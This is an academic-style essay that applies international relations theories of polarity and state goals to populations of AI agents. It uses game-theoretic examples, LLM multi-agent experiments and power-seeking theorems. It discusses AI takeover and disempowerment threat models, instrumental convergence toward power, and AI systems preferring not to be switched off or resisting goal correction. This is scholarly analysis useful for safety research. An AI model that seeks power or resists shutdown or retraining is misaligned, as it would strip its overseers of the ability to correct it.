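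In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) defines a multi-AI competition as a situation in which AI systems have different goals, each has only partial power over the world, and none can destroy or control another. Ten equally powerful AIs with the same goal would be multipolar on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition, but they would not count as a competition on Wu's.

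Wu also concludes that several AIs would be safer than one, largely because their goals would conflict. An AI that wanted to exterminate humanity might meet resistance from another that expected to lose by it. AIs occupied with their rivals might leave people time to recover. These arguments are reasonable for a world that fits the definition, but an assessor could not determine whether the actual world fits it by counting powerful AIs. Wu points out that selection may give different systems a common goal of not being switched off.

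Rival AIs could harm people without intending to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a long war between such AIs might leave humanity as a "civilian casualty", and their preference for many AIs depends on these wars being rare. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a small test in which language models played games where they could attack or remain at peace. War was more common in the multipolar version than in the two-agent baseline, and 51 of the 65 multipolar wars had more than one attacker. In another variant, the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, and every game ended in war.

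Games that offer attack as a standard move can't show how often AIs would fight outside the laboratory. But the results are evidence against the assumption that extra powers deter attack, and they show that factors other than the number of players matter even in a simple game.

Humans may lose their influence regardless of what the AIs do to each other. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argues that the central danger is the permanent disempowerment of humanity, whether by one system or by many. Chimpanzees have almost no power compared with humans, even though no single person or institution rules the world. Carlsmith concludes that knowing whether AI development leads to a unipolar outcome doesn't settle how much risk there is.

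Which remedies make sense depends on whether one AI is safer than several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say their recommendations should be reversed by anyone who thinks one AI is safer. Millidge argues that strong security would help stop a misaligned AI from taking over, but would equally stop an aligned AI from removing its misaligned rivals.

### Measuring concentration

Counting the powerful units requires a cut-off. If three agents have shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, one observer might call the system unipolar and another might count three units. The effective number of units avoids the cut-off by giving more weight to larger shares. In the four-agent market the squared shares add up to 0.30, which gives 3.33. For shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent the effective number is

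1 / (0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 1 / 0.815 ≈ 1.23.

The four-agent market is therefore slightly less concentrated than a market with three equal agents, and the other system is almost as concentrated as one with a single agent. Economists measure market concentration with the sum in the denominator, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

The effective number distinguishes these two systems well, but it can be the same for systems that differ in important ways. Suppose one agent has 50 per cent and five others have 10 each. The squared shares again add up to 0.30, so the effective number is 3.33. But all five smaller agents would have to combine just to equal the leader, whereas in the four-agent market B and C together are stronger than A. Millidge's argument about coalitions would apply much more readily to the four-agent market. An assessor who wants to describe only capabilities should therefore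 keep the full list of shares.

Even the full list leaves out the capability of anyone not on it, including humans. A, B, C and D together might have a thousandth of the capability of the human traders in the same market, or a thousand times as much. The effective number would be 3.33 in both cases, but Carlsmith's worry about disempowerment applies only to the second.

### Today's spread of capability

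Early in 2026, Millidge said that many competing AI companies seemed neck and neck, whereas OpenAI had once been clearly several years ahead. He thinks this helps explain why more people now expect a multipolar future. He also warns that a close race is weak evidence for such a future, since people who expect a singleton also predict a race before somebody wins.

Other gaps matter besides the one between the leading developers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The time it takes the best open-weight model to match the best model of any kind is roughly how long a few suppliers control a new capability. Developers can also keep their strongest models for their own use or offer them only to selected customers. A ranking of public products would then make capability look more evenly spread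 than it is.

Access can also change quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that leading AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over tax or regulation. The same thing could happen to an agent. Suppose B runs on a model rented from A's developer, and the developer ends the contract. If B can't find a replacement, A's share rises from 40 to 57 per cent and the effective number of units falls from 3.33 to 2.33, even though A's own capabilities haven't improved. B's original 30 per cent depended partly on access that A's developer controlled.

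### What a single capability score hides

A test score is a poor substitute for all this information, because a model that scores 20 per cent higher than another can't necessarily do 20 per cent more. Suppose three models score 60, 55 and 50 points on the same test. Treating the points as amounts of capability gives the models almost equal shares and an effective number of 2.98. But the extra points may come from the hardest problems, and a successful cyberattack may require the ability to solve those.

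The score also combines abilities that have different effects. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, being quick to attack and being quick to defend have opposite effects on the outcome, yet two agents could have the same overall score when one is quicker to attack and the other is quicker to defend. This problem may be limited, because Millidge finds that AI systems' abilities are more uniform across subjects than people's. If abilities do rise and fall together, a single score loses less information. It would still leave out how many copies an operator can afford to run, and which accounts and permissions those copies have.

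Scoring agents one at a time also misses capability that exists only in groups. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) examines how such capability could arise among agents that each fall short of general intelligence.

Measuring the spread directly would be better, but it is hard outside a controlled marketplace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats detecting concentrations of capability across a whole population of agents as an open problem. A platform operator can monitor the agents that trade on its platform, and could perhaps estimate the shares of A, B, C and D from its records. On the open web, agents interact without an operator between them, so by default nobody can add up the shares. Organisations could pool what they know or estimate the shares statistically from partial data, but these methods are at an early stage.

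## The argument that structure includes what agents want

Wendt (1999) argues in *Social Theory of International Politics* that shares of capability would predict very little even if an assessor could measure every agent's share exactly. He thinks Waltz gets his predictions by combining capabilities with an assumption about what states want, but leaves that assumption out of his definition of structure.

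### The assumption in Waltz's theory

Knowing which states are strong and which are weak isn't enough to predict what they will do, because states that wanted nothing would do nothing. Any theory like Waltz's therefore has to include some assumption about motives. Wendt finds two in Waltz's theory: that states put security first, and that they are self-regarding, meaning each cares only about its own security.

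Wendt accepts that states want to survive, but he points out that putting security first, as Waltz understands it, means more than this. A state could survive and also conquer its neighbours, or it could believe conquest is the only way to survive. Waltz's states are status quo states, which want to keep what they have and stop accumulating power once they feel safe. Revisionist states want to take territory from others or change the rules.

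Changing either assumption while keeping anarchy and the capabilities the same changes the predictions. Wendt concludes that the assumptions are part of the explanation, so a full statement of the theory should include them. He calls the missing part the distribution of interests, meaning which goals the units have and how common each goal is.

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, called Waltz's definition of structure "underspecified" because it cannot predict whether two states will be friends or enemies. His example is Canada and Cuba, which have similar positions next to a much stronger United States but very different reasons to worry about American forces.

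### Three populations of states

Wendt imagines three populations of states under the same anarchy. In one, revisionist states try to conquer each other and ignore each other's borders, so weak states often disappear. Many revisionists join a strong aggressor, hoping for a share of its gains.

Status quo states mostly leave each other alone, and even weak ones survive because nobody wants to conquer them. They can still fall into a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations alarm its neighbours and they arm in response. This sometimes leads to war, but Wendt expects such wars to be the exception.

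Collectivist states treat a threat to any other member as a threat to themselves, so they settle disputes by law and defend each other against outsiders. Wendt expects them to argue heatedly about who should pay for the common defence, but not to fight. He doubts that Britain worries much about a French attack, even though France has nuclear weapons.

The four-agent market can also illustrate this, with the same shares in every version. The compatible market resembles the status quo population, while in the hostile market, B, C and D have a revisionist's reason to attack A. In a collectivist version, the four agents might work for clients who pool their profits, so B would help A recover from a breakdown even if they sold the same product.

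Wendt allows that modern states may be mostly self-regarding and content with the status quo, and Waltz's predictions might hold for them. But those predictions would then describe only how such states behave under anarchy, not the effect of anarchy on states in general.

### Threat, gain and preference

Wendt takes the phrase "distribution of interests" from the political scientist Arthur Stein and credits Randall Schweller with the point about revisionist states. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) examines why states bandwagon, or join the stronger side in a conflict. Most scholars had treated balancing and bandwagoning as two ways of seeking security, but Schweller argues that states balance to protect what they have and usually bandwagon to gain something. A state must face a serious threat before it will balance effectively, but it can bandwagon without facing any threat. In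 the hostile market, D might join B's attack on A for a share of the customers, even though A had never threatened D.

The difference matters for policy. In 1947 the American official Dean Acheson warned that if Greece came under Soviet control, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of western Europe would feel the effects. He was right to worry if states mostly bandwagon, but if they mostly balance, a Soviet gain in Greece would have united the others against the Soviet Union.

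Stephen Walt changed Waltz's theory in another way, arguing that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. As Schweller summarises it, a threat depends on a state's total power, how near it is, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. This helps explain why the winning coalitions in both world wars grew larger than necessary to match their enemies' power. Two of the four factors are capabilities, and only the last concerns goals. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of distance is probably access, such as whether one agent can write to another's database.

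Apparent intentions are hard to establish, even in hindsight. Robert Kaufman objected that the western democracies were slow to balance against Hitler, even though he had given ample warning of his aims. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds this convincing. But if historians judged how threatening Germany looked by how other states reacted, no reaction could count against Walt's theory. An assessor who adds goals to a description of agents therefore needs evidence for those goals besides the behaviour they are meant to explain.

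Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), goes further than Walt and argues that the configuration of state preferences matters most in world politics. He distinguishes preferences, which rank outcomes, from strategies, which are ways of reaching those outcomes. "Containing" a rival is a strategy, because a government would have no use for it if the rival disappeared. In the hostile market, B's wish to sell printers is closer to a preference, and undercutting A's prices is a strategy. Moravcsik also thinks analysis should start with preferences, because they determine when realist assumptions hold.

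### Three games between equal agents

Game theory lists what each player can do separately from how each player ranks the outcomes. Suppose two AI agents, X and Y, have the same underlying model, budget and permissions. Each must choose between restraint and attack without knowing the other's choice. An attack might mean flooding the other's shop with fake orders.

Each agent ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table shows one agent's ranking in three well-known games. In each game, the other agent has the same ranking from its own point of view.

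| Result | Assurance Game | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| This agent attacks, the other shows restraint | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both attack | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| This agent shows restraint, the other attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice. The Assurance Game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual attack. If Y shows restraint, X does better by doing the same (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and if Y attacks, X does better by attacking too (2 instead of 1).

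X's choice therefore depends on what it expects Y to do. Let *p* be the probability that Y shows restraint, and treat the ranks as amounts.

- Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*.
- Attack is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.
- Restraint is worth more when 1 + 3*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 0.5.

X should therefore show restraint if it thinks Y is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. At exactly 50 per cent, X does equally well on average with either choice, so there is a third equilibrium in which each agent chooses at random with equal odds.

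In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by attacking, whether the other shows restraint (4 against 3) or attacks (2 against 1). Mutual attack is therefore the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual restraint. Attacking is also always better in Deadlock (4 against 2, or 3 against 1), but there both agents prefer mutual attack to mutual restraint.

The three games have different remedies. In the Assurance Game, giving each agent good evidence that the other will show restraint may be enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents would welcome a marketplace rule that reliably punished attackers. In Deadlock, neither agent would welcome that rule, so the marketplace would have to impose it against their wishes, or the operators would have to change the agents' goals.

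Wendt uses two of these games to make his point about polarity. He suggests that two great powers that are friends might be in an Assurance Game, and two that are enemies might be in Deadlock. His point depends only on how the players rank the outcomes. X and Y have equal capabilities in all three games.

The games also show why Moravcsik's distinction matters. Someone who saw X and Y attack each other could not tell which of the three games they were playing, because mutual attack is an equilibrium in all of them. In the Assurance Game, X and Y might fight even though both like peace best.

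Capability still affects the rankings. If Y could retaliate severely, X might no longer prefer attacking to mutual restraint. Each rank reflects both what an agent wants and what it can get, so the games show only that knowing agents' capabilities is not enough to predict their behaviour.

Goals can also change the game even when the material results stay the same. Suppose the numbers for the Prisoner's Dilemma are profits in thousands of dollars, and each agent now values the other's profit as much as its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 + 3 = 6 to each agent, a one-sided attack is worth 4 + 1 = 5, and mutual attack is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so each agent now prefers restraint whatever the other does.

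If each agent instead counted the other's profit as an equal loss to itself, attack would always be better than restraint. Mutual restraint and mutual attack would both be worth zero to each agent. Wendt's 1992 article describes similar differences among states, which may welcome another state's security, be indifferent to it, or treat another's gain as their own loss.

### Whether goals belong to the system or its members

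Waltz would call it reductionist to include goals in structure, because goals are traits of the system's members. Wendt replies that the distribution of interests belongs to the system just as the distribution of capabilities does, because its effects cannot be explained by the traits of individual members alone. For example, collectivist and revisionist states would each probably do badly among states of the other kind.

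To make the reply more precise, suppose some agents in a large population have the Assurance ranking and the rest have the Deadlock ranking. They meet in random pairs, and no agent can tell which ranking the other has. Deadlock agents always attack.

If 30 per cent are Deadlock agents and all the others show restraint, restraint is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 to an Assurance agent, while attack is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. If the proportion of Deadlock agents rises to 60 per cent, restraint is worth 2.2 and attack 2.4, so the Assurance agents should attack too, even though their own goals have not changed. Someone who examined one Assurance agent could not predict what it would do without also knowing the proportion of Deadlock agents in the population.

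Waltz might still object that goals come from inside the units. Moravcsik accepts this for states and traces their preferences to the domestic groups that governments represent. But a state's strength also comes largely from inside, for instance from its economy and political stability. If internal origins excluded goals from structure, they would exclude capabilities too.

Davide Fiammenghi (2018) makes a different objection in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, an article that borrows Wendt's title. He argues that Waltz never assumed that states share a single motive. Waltz's states may be peaceful, greedy or anything in between, and the system remains competitive unless all or almost all of them become permanently peaceful. A state may have to ally with a country whose ideology it detests because a third country threatens them both, and states with quite different beliefs can face the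 same choice centuries later. Fiammenghi adds that each of Wendt's three populations is made up entirely of one type, which is logically possible but unlikely in practice.

This seems a fairer reading of Waltz, who does mention states with many different aims. But "not all permanently peaceful" is a statement about the distribution of goals, and Fiammenghi agrees that structural theories make such assumptions. The remaining dispute is over whether the distribution varies enough, and affects behaviour enough, to need tracking.

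The answer depends partly on how much damage an attack does. Suppose that being attacked while showing restraint is worth −10 in the Assurance Game instead of 1. Agents still rank the four outcomes in the same order, but restraint is now the better choice only if the other agent is more than about 92 per cent likely to show it. If 10 per cent of the population were Deadlock agents, that would be enough to make the others attack. This supports Waltz's argument where a surprise attack could be fatal. Where an attack does little harm, or a marketplace can reverse it, the proportion of each type of agent matters much more.

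In his 1992 article, Wendt accepts that one predatory state can defeat a hundred pacifist ones, because under anarchy nobody is bound to protect them. But he thinks the result depends on how the other states have come to regard each other by the time the predator appears. States that already defend each other may defeat it together, whereas states that distrust each other will struggle to form an alliance. A description of the predator alone is therefore not enough to predict the result.

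Fiammenghi's point about uniform populations is weaker for AI agents than for states, because one developer can give thousands of copies the same instructions. But users add their own goals, so most populations of agents will probably still be mixed.

### The cost in simplicity

Waltz's argument from parsimony also applies here, since adding goals makes a description longer. Equal capability takes one line to record, but X and Y can each rank the four results in 24 ways, not counting ties, which makes 576 combinations.

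Most of these differences do not affect what the agents do. To find X's best choice, an assessor needs to know only whether X prefers restraint or attack when Y shows restraint, and which X prefers when Y attacks. These two answers divide all 24 rankings into four kinds of agent. To tell the Prisoner's Dilemma from Deadlock, the assessor must also know whether X prefers mutual restraint to mutual attack. Three questions per agent are manageable in a game with two choices, but the number would grow quickly in a real market.

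Walt claimed that his theory explained more than the traditional balance of power "with equal parsimony". This is hard to accept, since he replaces one factor with four. Moravcsik better defends the greater complexity of his theory, arguing that it explains more because a few assumptions about preferences can cover trade as well as war, and dictatorships as well as democracies. *New Realist Research on Alliances* (Schweller, 1997) presents the newer realist work as refining Waltz's claim about balancing rather than refuting it, which suggests that the extra detail is compatible with the simpler theory.

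A description that leaves out goals loses little when they do not vary. Wendt says that where interests and shared ideas are stable, as they were for much of the Cold War, changes in capability may explain a great deal. Similarly, if A's share of the hostile market rose from 40 to 60 per cent and nobody's goals changed, an assessor could learn much of what had changed from the new shares.

### What capability does by itself

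Wendt thinks goals explain only part of what happens, because physical facts have effects of their own. He calls this position "rump materialism". Weak states usually cannot conquer strong ones, however much they want to. The kind of technology matters as well as the amount, since an army with tanks will usually beat one with spears. Geography and natural resources also limit what a society can do.

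An AI agent without access to a payment system cannot empty an account there, whether it is hostile or has misunderstood an instruction. An assessor can therefore sometimes rule out a particular harm by checking what the agents can do, without investigating their goals.

It is harder to predict what an agent will do from its capabilities when it has several options. Wendt points out that Germany's greater military power limits what Denmark could do against it, but that limit makes no difference to their relations if neither would consider war. It would matter again if either country's goals changed. An assessor therefore has reason to record capabilities that an agent shows no sign of wanting to use.

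### The further claim about ideas

Wendt also argues that interests consist largely of ideas. His 1992 article combines this claim with the argument that structure includes interests, by adding to Waltz's definition a structure of identities and interests that states create through shared understandings. In his 1999 book, he separates the two and says that adding interests to the theory could count as a friendly amendment to realism, since interests might have purely material causes. His claim that interests are mostly ideas is harder to reconcile with realism.

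In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones do. This is good evidence that the number of weapons does not determine the threat. To show that the difference consists of shared ideas, Wendt also has to explain what makes Britain a friend.

He argues that all states share human needs such as security, so these needs cannot explain why only some states are revisionist. A state that sees itself as a victim or a master race may want conquests that a state satisfied with its position does not. But material differences could also play a part, since a country short of food or oil may want its neighbour's land for those resources.

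Fiammenghi objects that Wendt confuses two meanings of "shared". Enemies may understand each other's threats without accepting any common norms. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other, but this did not give them a common culture in the sense of common values. Even if he is right, the argument about interests still holds, because the three games require only that agents rank outcomes differently, whatever the source of those rankings.

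An assessor of AI agents can therefore accept the argument about interests without deciding whether interests are made of ideas. B might gain from A's ruin because a client told it to maximise sales, or because its developer trained it to seek market share. The assessor can record that B gains in either case.

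## Three arguments for leaving goals out

An assessor could accept that goals affect what agents do and still leave them out of the description. Goals might be impossible to know, nearly all goals might lead to the same behaviour, or competition might remove the agents whose goals are unusual. If any of these were true, the shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 might be enough to describe the system.

### Planning for what others could do

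Governments cannot directly observe each other's intentions, and a friendly government may turn hostile. A state that trusts the wrong neighbour may not survive the mistake. Some realists conclude that prudent states plan for what their neighbours could do, whatever those neighbours seem to want. If every state plans this way, states' real intentions don't affect their behaviour, and an observer can predict it from capabilities alone.

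The Assurance Game, in which both agents like mutual restraint best, shows how bad a mistake has to be for this to work. With the original payoffs, X had to be more than 50 per cent sure that Y would show restraint before doing the same. When the payoff for showing restraint against an attacker was −10 instead of 1, X had to be about 92 per cent sure. Now suppose that payoff is −20, and let *p* again be the probability that Y shows restraint.

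- Restraint is worth 4*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 24*p* − 20.
- Attack is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.
- Restraint is worth more when 23*p* > 22, which means *p* must be above about 96 per cent.

Both agents still prefer peace, but each will attack unless it is almost certain that the other will show restraint. Adding agents makes this worse. Suppose X has to choose one policy towards 30 agents, and an attack by any of them would do it just as much harm. X must then be 96 per cent sure that all 30 will show restraint. If they decide independently, X must be about 99.85 per cent sure of each one.

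The threshold depends on two quantities. Let L be what X loses by showing restraint instead of attacking when Y attacks, and let G be what X gains by showing restraint instead of attacking when Y shows restraint. X should show restraint when

*p* > L / (L + G).

In the example, L is 22 and G is 1. But G depends on what the agents want from each other. If trade between X and Y made mutual restraint worth 25 instead of 4, G would also be 22 and the threshold would fall back to 50 per cent. So to tell whether prudent agents will ignore each other's intentions, an assessor needs to know how much they value peace, which depends partly on their goals.

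The game also gives X no way to protect itself except by attacking. Suppose X could instead improve its security, for a payoff of 3.5 if Y shows restraint and 1.5 if Y attacks. Security would then be X's best choice whenever it thinks Y is between 50 and about 98 per cent likely to show restraint. The original game predicts an attack for most of that range. Whether a good defence exists depends mostly on capabilities, so a realist can accept this point, but a good defence makes planning for the worst much less likely to end in war.

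Wendt accepts that assuming the worst may be rational when two peoples meet for the first time and a single mistake would be fatal. But he argues that modern states have dealt with each other for decades or centuries, acting on guesses about each other's intentions and revising them after seeing what happened. They know each other's grievances and how each usually settles disputes. He doubts it would be rational for France to ignore this knowledge and assume the worst about Germany, or for Canada to do so about the United States. The Canadian example has looked less safe since late 2024, when Donald Trump began talking about making Canada the fifty-first American state. What states learn from experience can go out of date, but that is a reason to keep revising it rather than ignore it.

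### Whether AI agents are easier to read than states

Most AI agents have hardly any shared history, but people can study them in ways that nobody could study a government. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a strategy for a game in plain English and then turn it into code. A developer can read such a strategy, test it and reject it before the agent acts. The researchers also ran each strategy against every possible record of its opponents' choices in a four-player game of seven rounds, a total of 5,461 situations.

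This was possible because each strategy was a fixed program that chose between two actions. An agent that consults a language model at every step has no such program to read, and it could meet a practically unlimited number of situations. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Many agents share an underlying model, but the same experiment suggests that testing one agent would not reveal the intentions of all the others. In a game about contributing to a common fund, strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68 per cent of the time when the model was prompted to take a collective attitude and 8 per cent when it was prompted to take a selfish one.

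Reading the instructions isn't enough either. Willis and colleagues used four words for each attitude, and those for the collective attitude included "altruistic", "prosocial" and "collective". In a game about harvesting a shared resource, the strategies that each of the three models wrote for "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those for the other three words.

A's developer could also retrain or replace A's model overnight, and a year of good behaviour would then be evidence about a model that A no longer uses.

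How easy an AI agent is to understand therefore depends on who is observing it. A's developer may be able to inspect its instructions and test it thousands of times, while B sees only A's prices. B might be unable to tell that A is harmless, even though a well-placed assessor knows it is. If B then attacked out of fear, an assessor who had recorded what B could find out about A could have foreseen the attack. The argument from uncertainty is thus better at explaining how poorly informed agents might behave than at showing that assessors should limit themselves to what those agents know.

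It also assumes that the agents are prudent in the realist's sense, meaning that they assume the worst about strangers. That prudence is itself a disposition, and an AI agent may not have it.

### Whether almost any goal leads to power

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that one can predict much of what an advanced AI would do without knowing its goals. Bostrom thinks an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. But an agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to calculate digits of pi would both do better if they kept running, kept their present goals, became more intelligent, developed better technology and acquired more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) observes that many, if not all, of these aims are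 forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens.

The thesis would supply the motive that a capabilities-only description leaves out. If every agent wants more power, the agents differ mainly in how much they can get, and the description doesn't need to include what they want it for.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's surroundings as a set of states with moves between them. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and a state's power is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals.

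For example, suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in a single state and stays there. If it goes right, it can choose either of two other states to stay in. The rewards of the three states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

- On the left, the agent has to accept whatever reward that state has, which averages 1/2.
- On the right, it can take the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3.
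- The best of the three states is equally likely to be any of them, so going right is best for two thirds of the possible goals.

With ten states on the right instead of two, the average there would be 10/11, and going right would be best for about 91 per cent of goals.

The conclusion doesn't depend on drawing the rewards this way. Any three different rewards, such as 9, 5 and 1, can be assigned to the three states in six orders, and the largest falls on the right in four of them. Turner and colleagues use a general version of this counting argument to prove their main results.

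Turner and colleagues show that, in many environments where an agent cannot be restarted once switched off, most goals favour staying on if the agent maximises its average reward over the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, most goals the player could have are unrelated to the usual score, but most of these still make it best not to die immediately.

### Objections to the theorems

These results describe agents that always choose perfectly in a finite environment. They also rest on counting possible goals as if each were equally likely, whereas developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but expect their main conclusions to hold more widely.

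Even within such models, the more powerful position isn't always the one to aim for. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of goals. Similarly, suppose a distant town has three shops and a nearby village has branches of two of them. The town offers more choice, but a shopper who is equally likely to need any one of the three should go to the village two times in three.

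Gallow's more basic objection, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he cares more about the time it would take. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to start by acquiring resources or improving its own intelligence, since that would delay the delivery.

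One reply is that gaining power would cost a superintelligent agent very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's goals.

He then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. More choices later may sometimes mean more power, but he warns that the two are different. More options can take longer to think about, and having more options than others do can cause resentment.

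Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the first position is better in every direction, as it might be with extra money or computing power, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. This result partly answers the objection about costs, but it doesn't establish how large a risk the agent would accept.

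Real choices rarely fit these conditions, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. His proof compares two kinds of power over ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows how well two agents would do in each position, on a scale from 0 to 1.

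| What the agent can do | Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Triple the relative chance of any one outcome | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please would choose the first position and the agent that is hard to please would choose the second, so neither position is simply more powerful. This is a serious problem for the capabilities-only description, which must rank capabilities before it can divide capability into shares. If D can block any one transaction in a market and C can greatly improve the chances of any one sale, which of them has more power depends partly on their goals.

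Thorstad is the most sceptical of these critics. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues, in Tarsney's summary, that the theorems do not strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. He extends the criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), concluding that none of the leading defences establishes the thesis in a strong enough form to support those fears.

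But a weaker form could still matter to an assessor, because a tendency too weak to predict what a particular agent will do can justify precautions. Tarsney points out that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### How much power, and at whose expense

Even if the thesis is sound and A, B, C and D all want more power, they might want very different amounts. An agent that wants to order one printer needs a little money and a few minutes of computing time, while an agent that wants to sell as many printers as possible can always use more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power needn't destroy every competitor, since it may also care a little about the people who live in rival states.

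How much the thesis predicts also depends on what an agent could realistically achieve. Tarsney thinks that nearly absolute power would tempt almost any agent with a good chance of getting it, unless the attempt had serious downsides or the agent already expected to do very well without it. He expects the thesis to predict much less in a world with many powerful agents, where none can dominate and trying to do so is risky. That makes it more useful for analysing a race towards a single dominant AI than for analysing an ordinary market.

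One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings the others suggest. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. People compete for power when they want different toppings and refuse to give way. Turner and colleagues suspect that power-seeking agents would often gather resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when this would happen.

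In the compatible market, all four agents might want more computing power. If they can buy it from a large supplier at a steady price, B's purchases don't harm A. If the supply is fixed, the agents are in conflict even though they sell different products. Scarcity can therefore turn compatible final goals into conflicting instrumental ones, which supports the thesis. But the assessor can't identify this conflict from the agents' shares without also knowing what the agents need and how much of it is available.

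Goal preservation matters because developers may find it hard to correct a harmful goal by retraining if agents protect their goals. Gallow finds that a rational agent would tend to keep its desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An assessor who expects agents to resist correction would therefore have to test whether they do.

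Even if the thesis held without exception, the explanation would still include one goal, which is seeking power. An assessor could leave that goal out of the description only because every agent shared it, just as every state in Waltz's theory is assumed to seek survival.

### Selection in large and small groups

Competition might make agents alike even if their makers had different intentions, as Waltz thought it did with states. If aggressive agents earn more, people will switch to them, and a developer who wanted a gentler agent will lose customers. An assessor could then ignore what developers intended and ask only which behavior competition rewards.

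Willis and colleagues simulated this process using strategies from three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They ran the models with little reasoning to save money. Each model wrote 512 strategies with a Collective attitude and 512 with a Selfish one for each of three games, 9,216 in all. The games lasted 20 rounds, and the agents could not communicate or tell each other apart.

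- In the public goods game, each agent keeps one unit or puts it into a common fund. The fund doubles and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. Each contributor gives up one unit, so an agent does best when enough others pay.
- In the common resource game, agents harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that grows back. If everyone harvests heavily in the same round, the stock disappears for good.

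The simulation had 512 users, each with one model and one attitude. After a few games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if both had earned the same and 73 per cent if the other user had earned the maximum and the first the minimum. A single comparison therefore had a small effect, but the process ran for 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is 0 per cent when the group earns the lowest possible total and 100 per cent when it earns the highest.

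| Game | Group size | Users with a Collective attitude | Welfare | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
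| Common resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

In groups of 64, imitation favoured the Selfish attitude in all three games, and the groups did badly. Willis and colleagues think cooperation survived better in some of the small groups because a group of four is sometimes entirely Collective by chance. Such a group earns a lot, so others copy its members.

Agents in the larger groups also had a stronger incentive not to contribute in the public goods game. In a group of four, an agent that contributes one unit gets half of it back, so it loses 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back only about 0.03, so it loses about 0.97. Some of the collapse may therefore come from this larger loss rather than from the way groups form.

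The result gives some support to the capabilities-only view. All the agents in a game had the same powers, so the effective number of units in a group was 4 or 64, and that number predicted a great deal. The figures fit well with Waltz's claim that small groups manage common affairs more easily.

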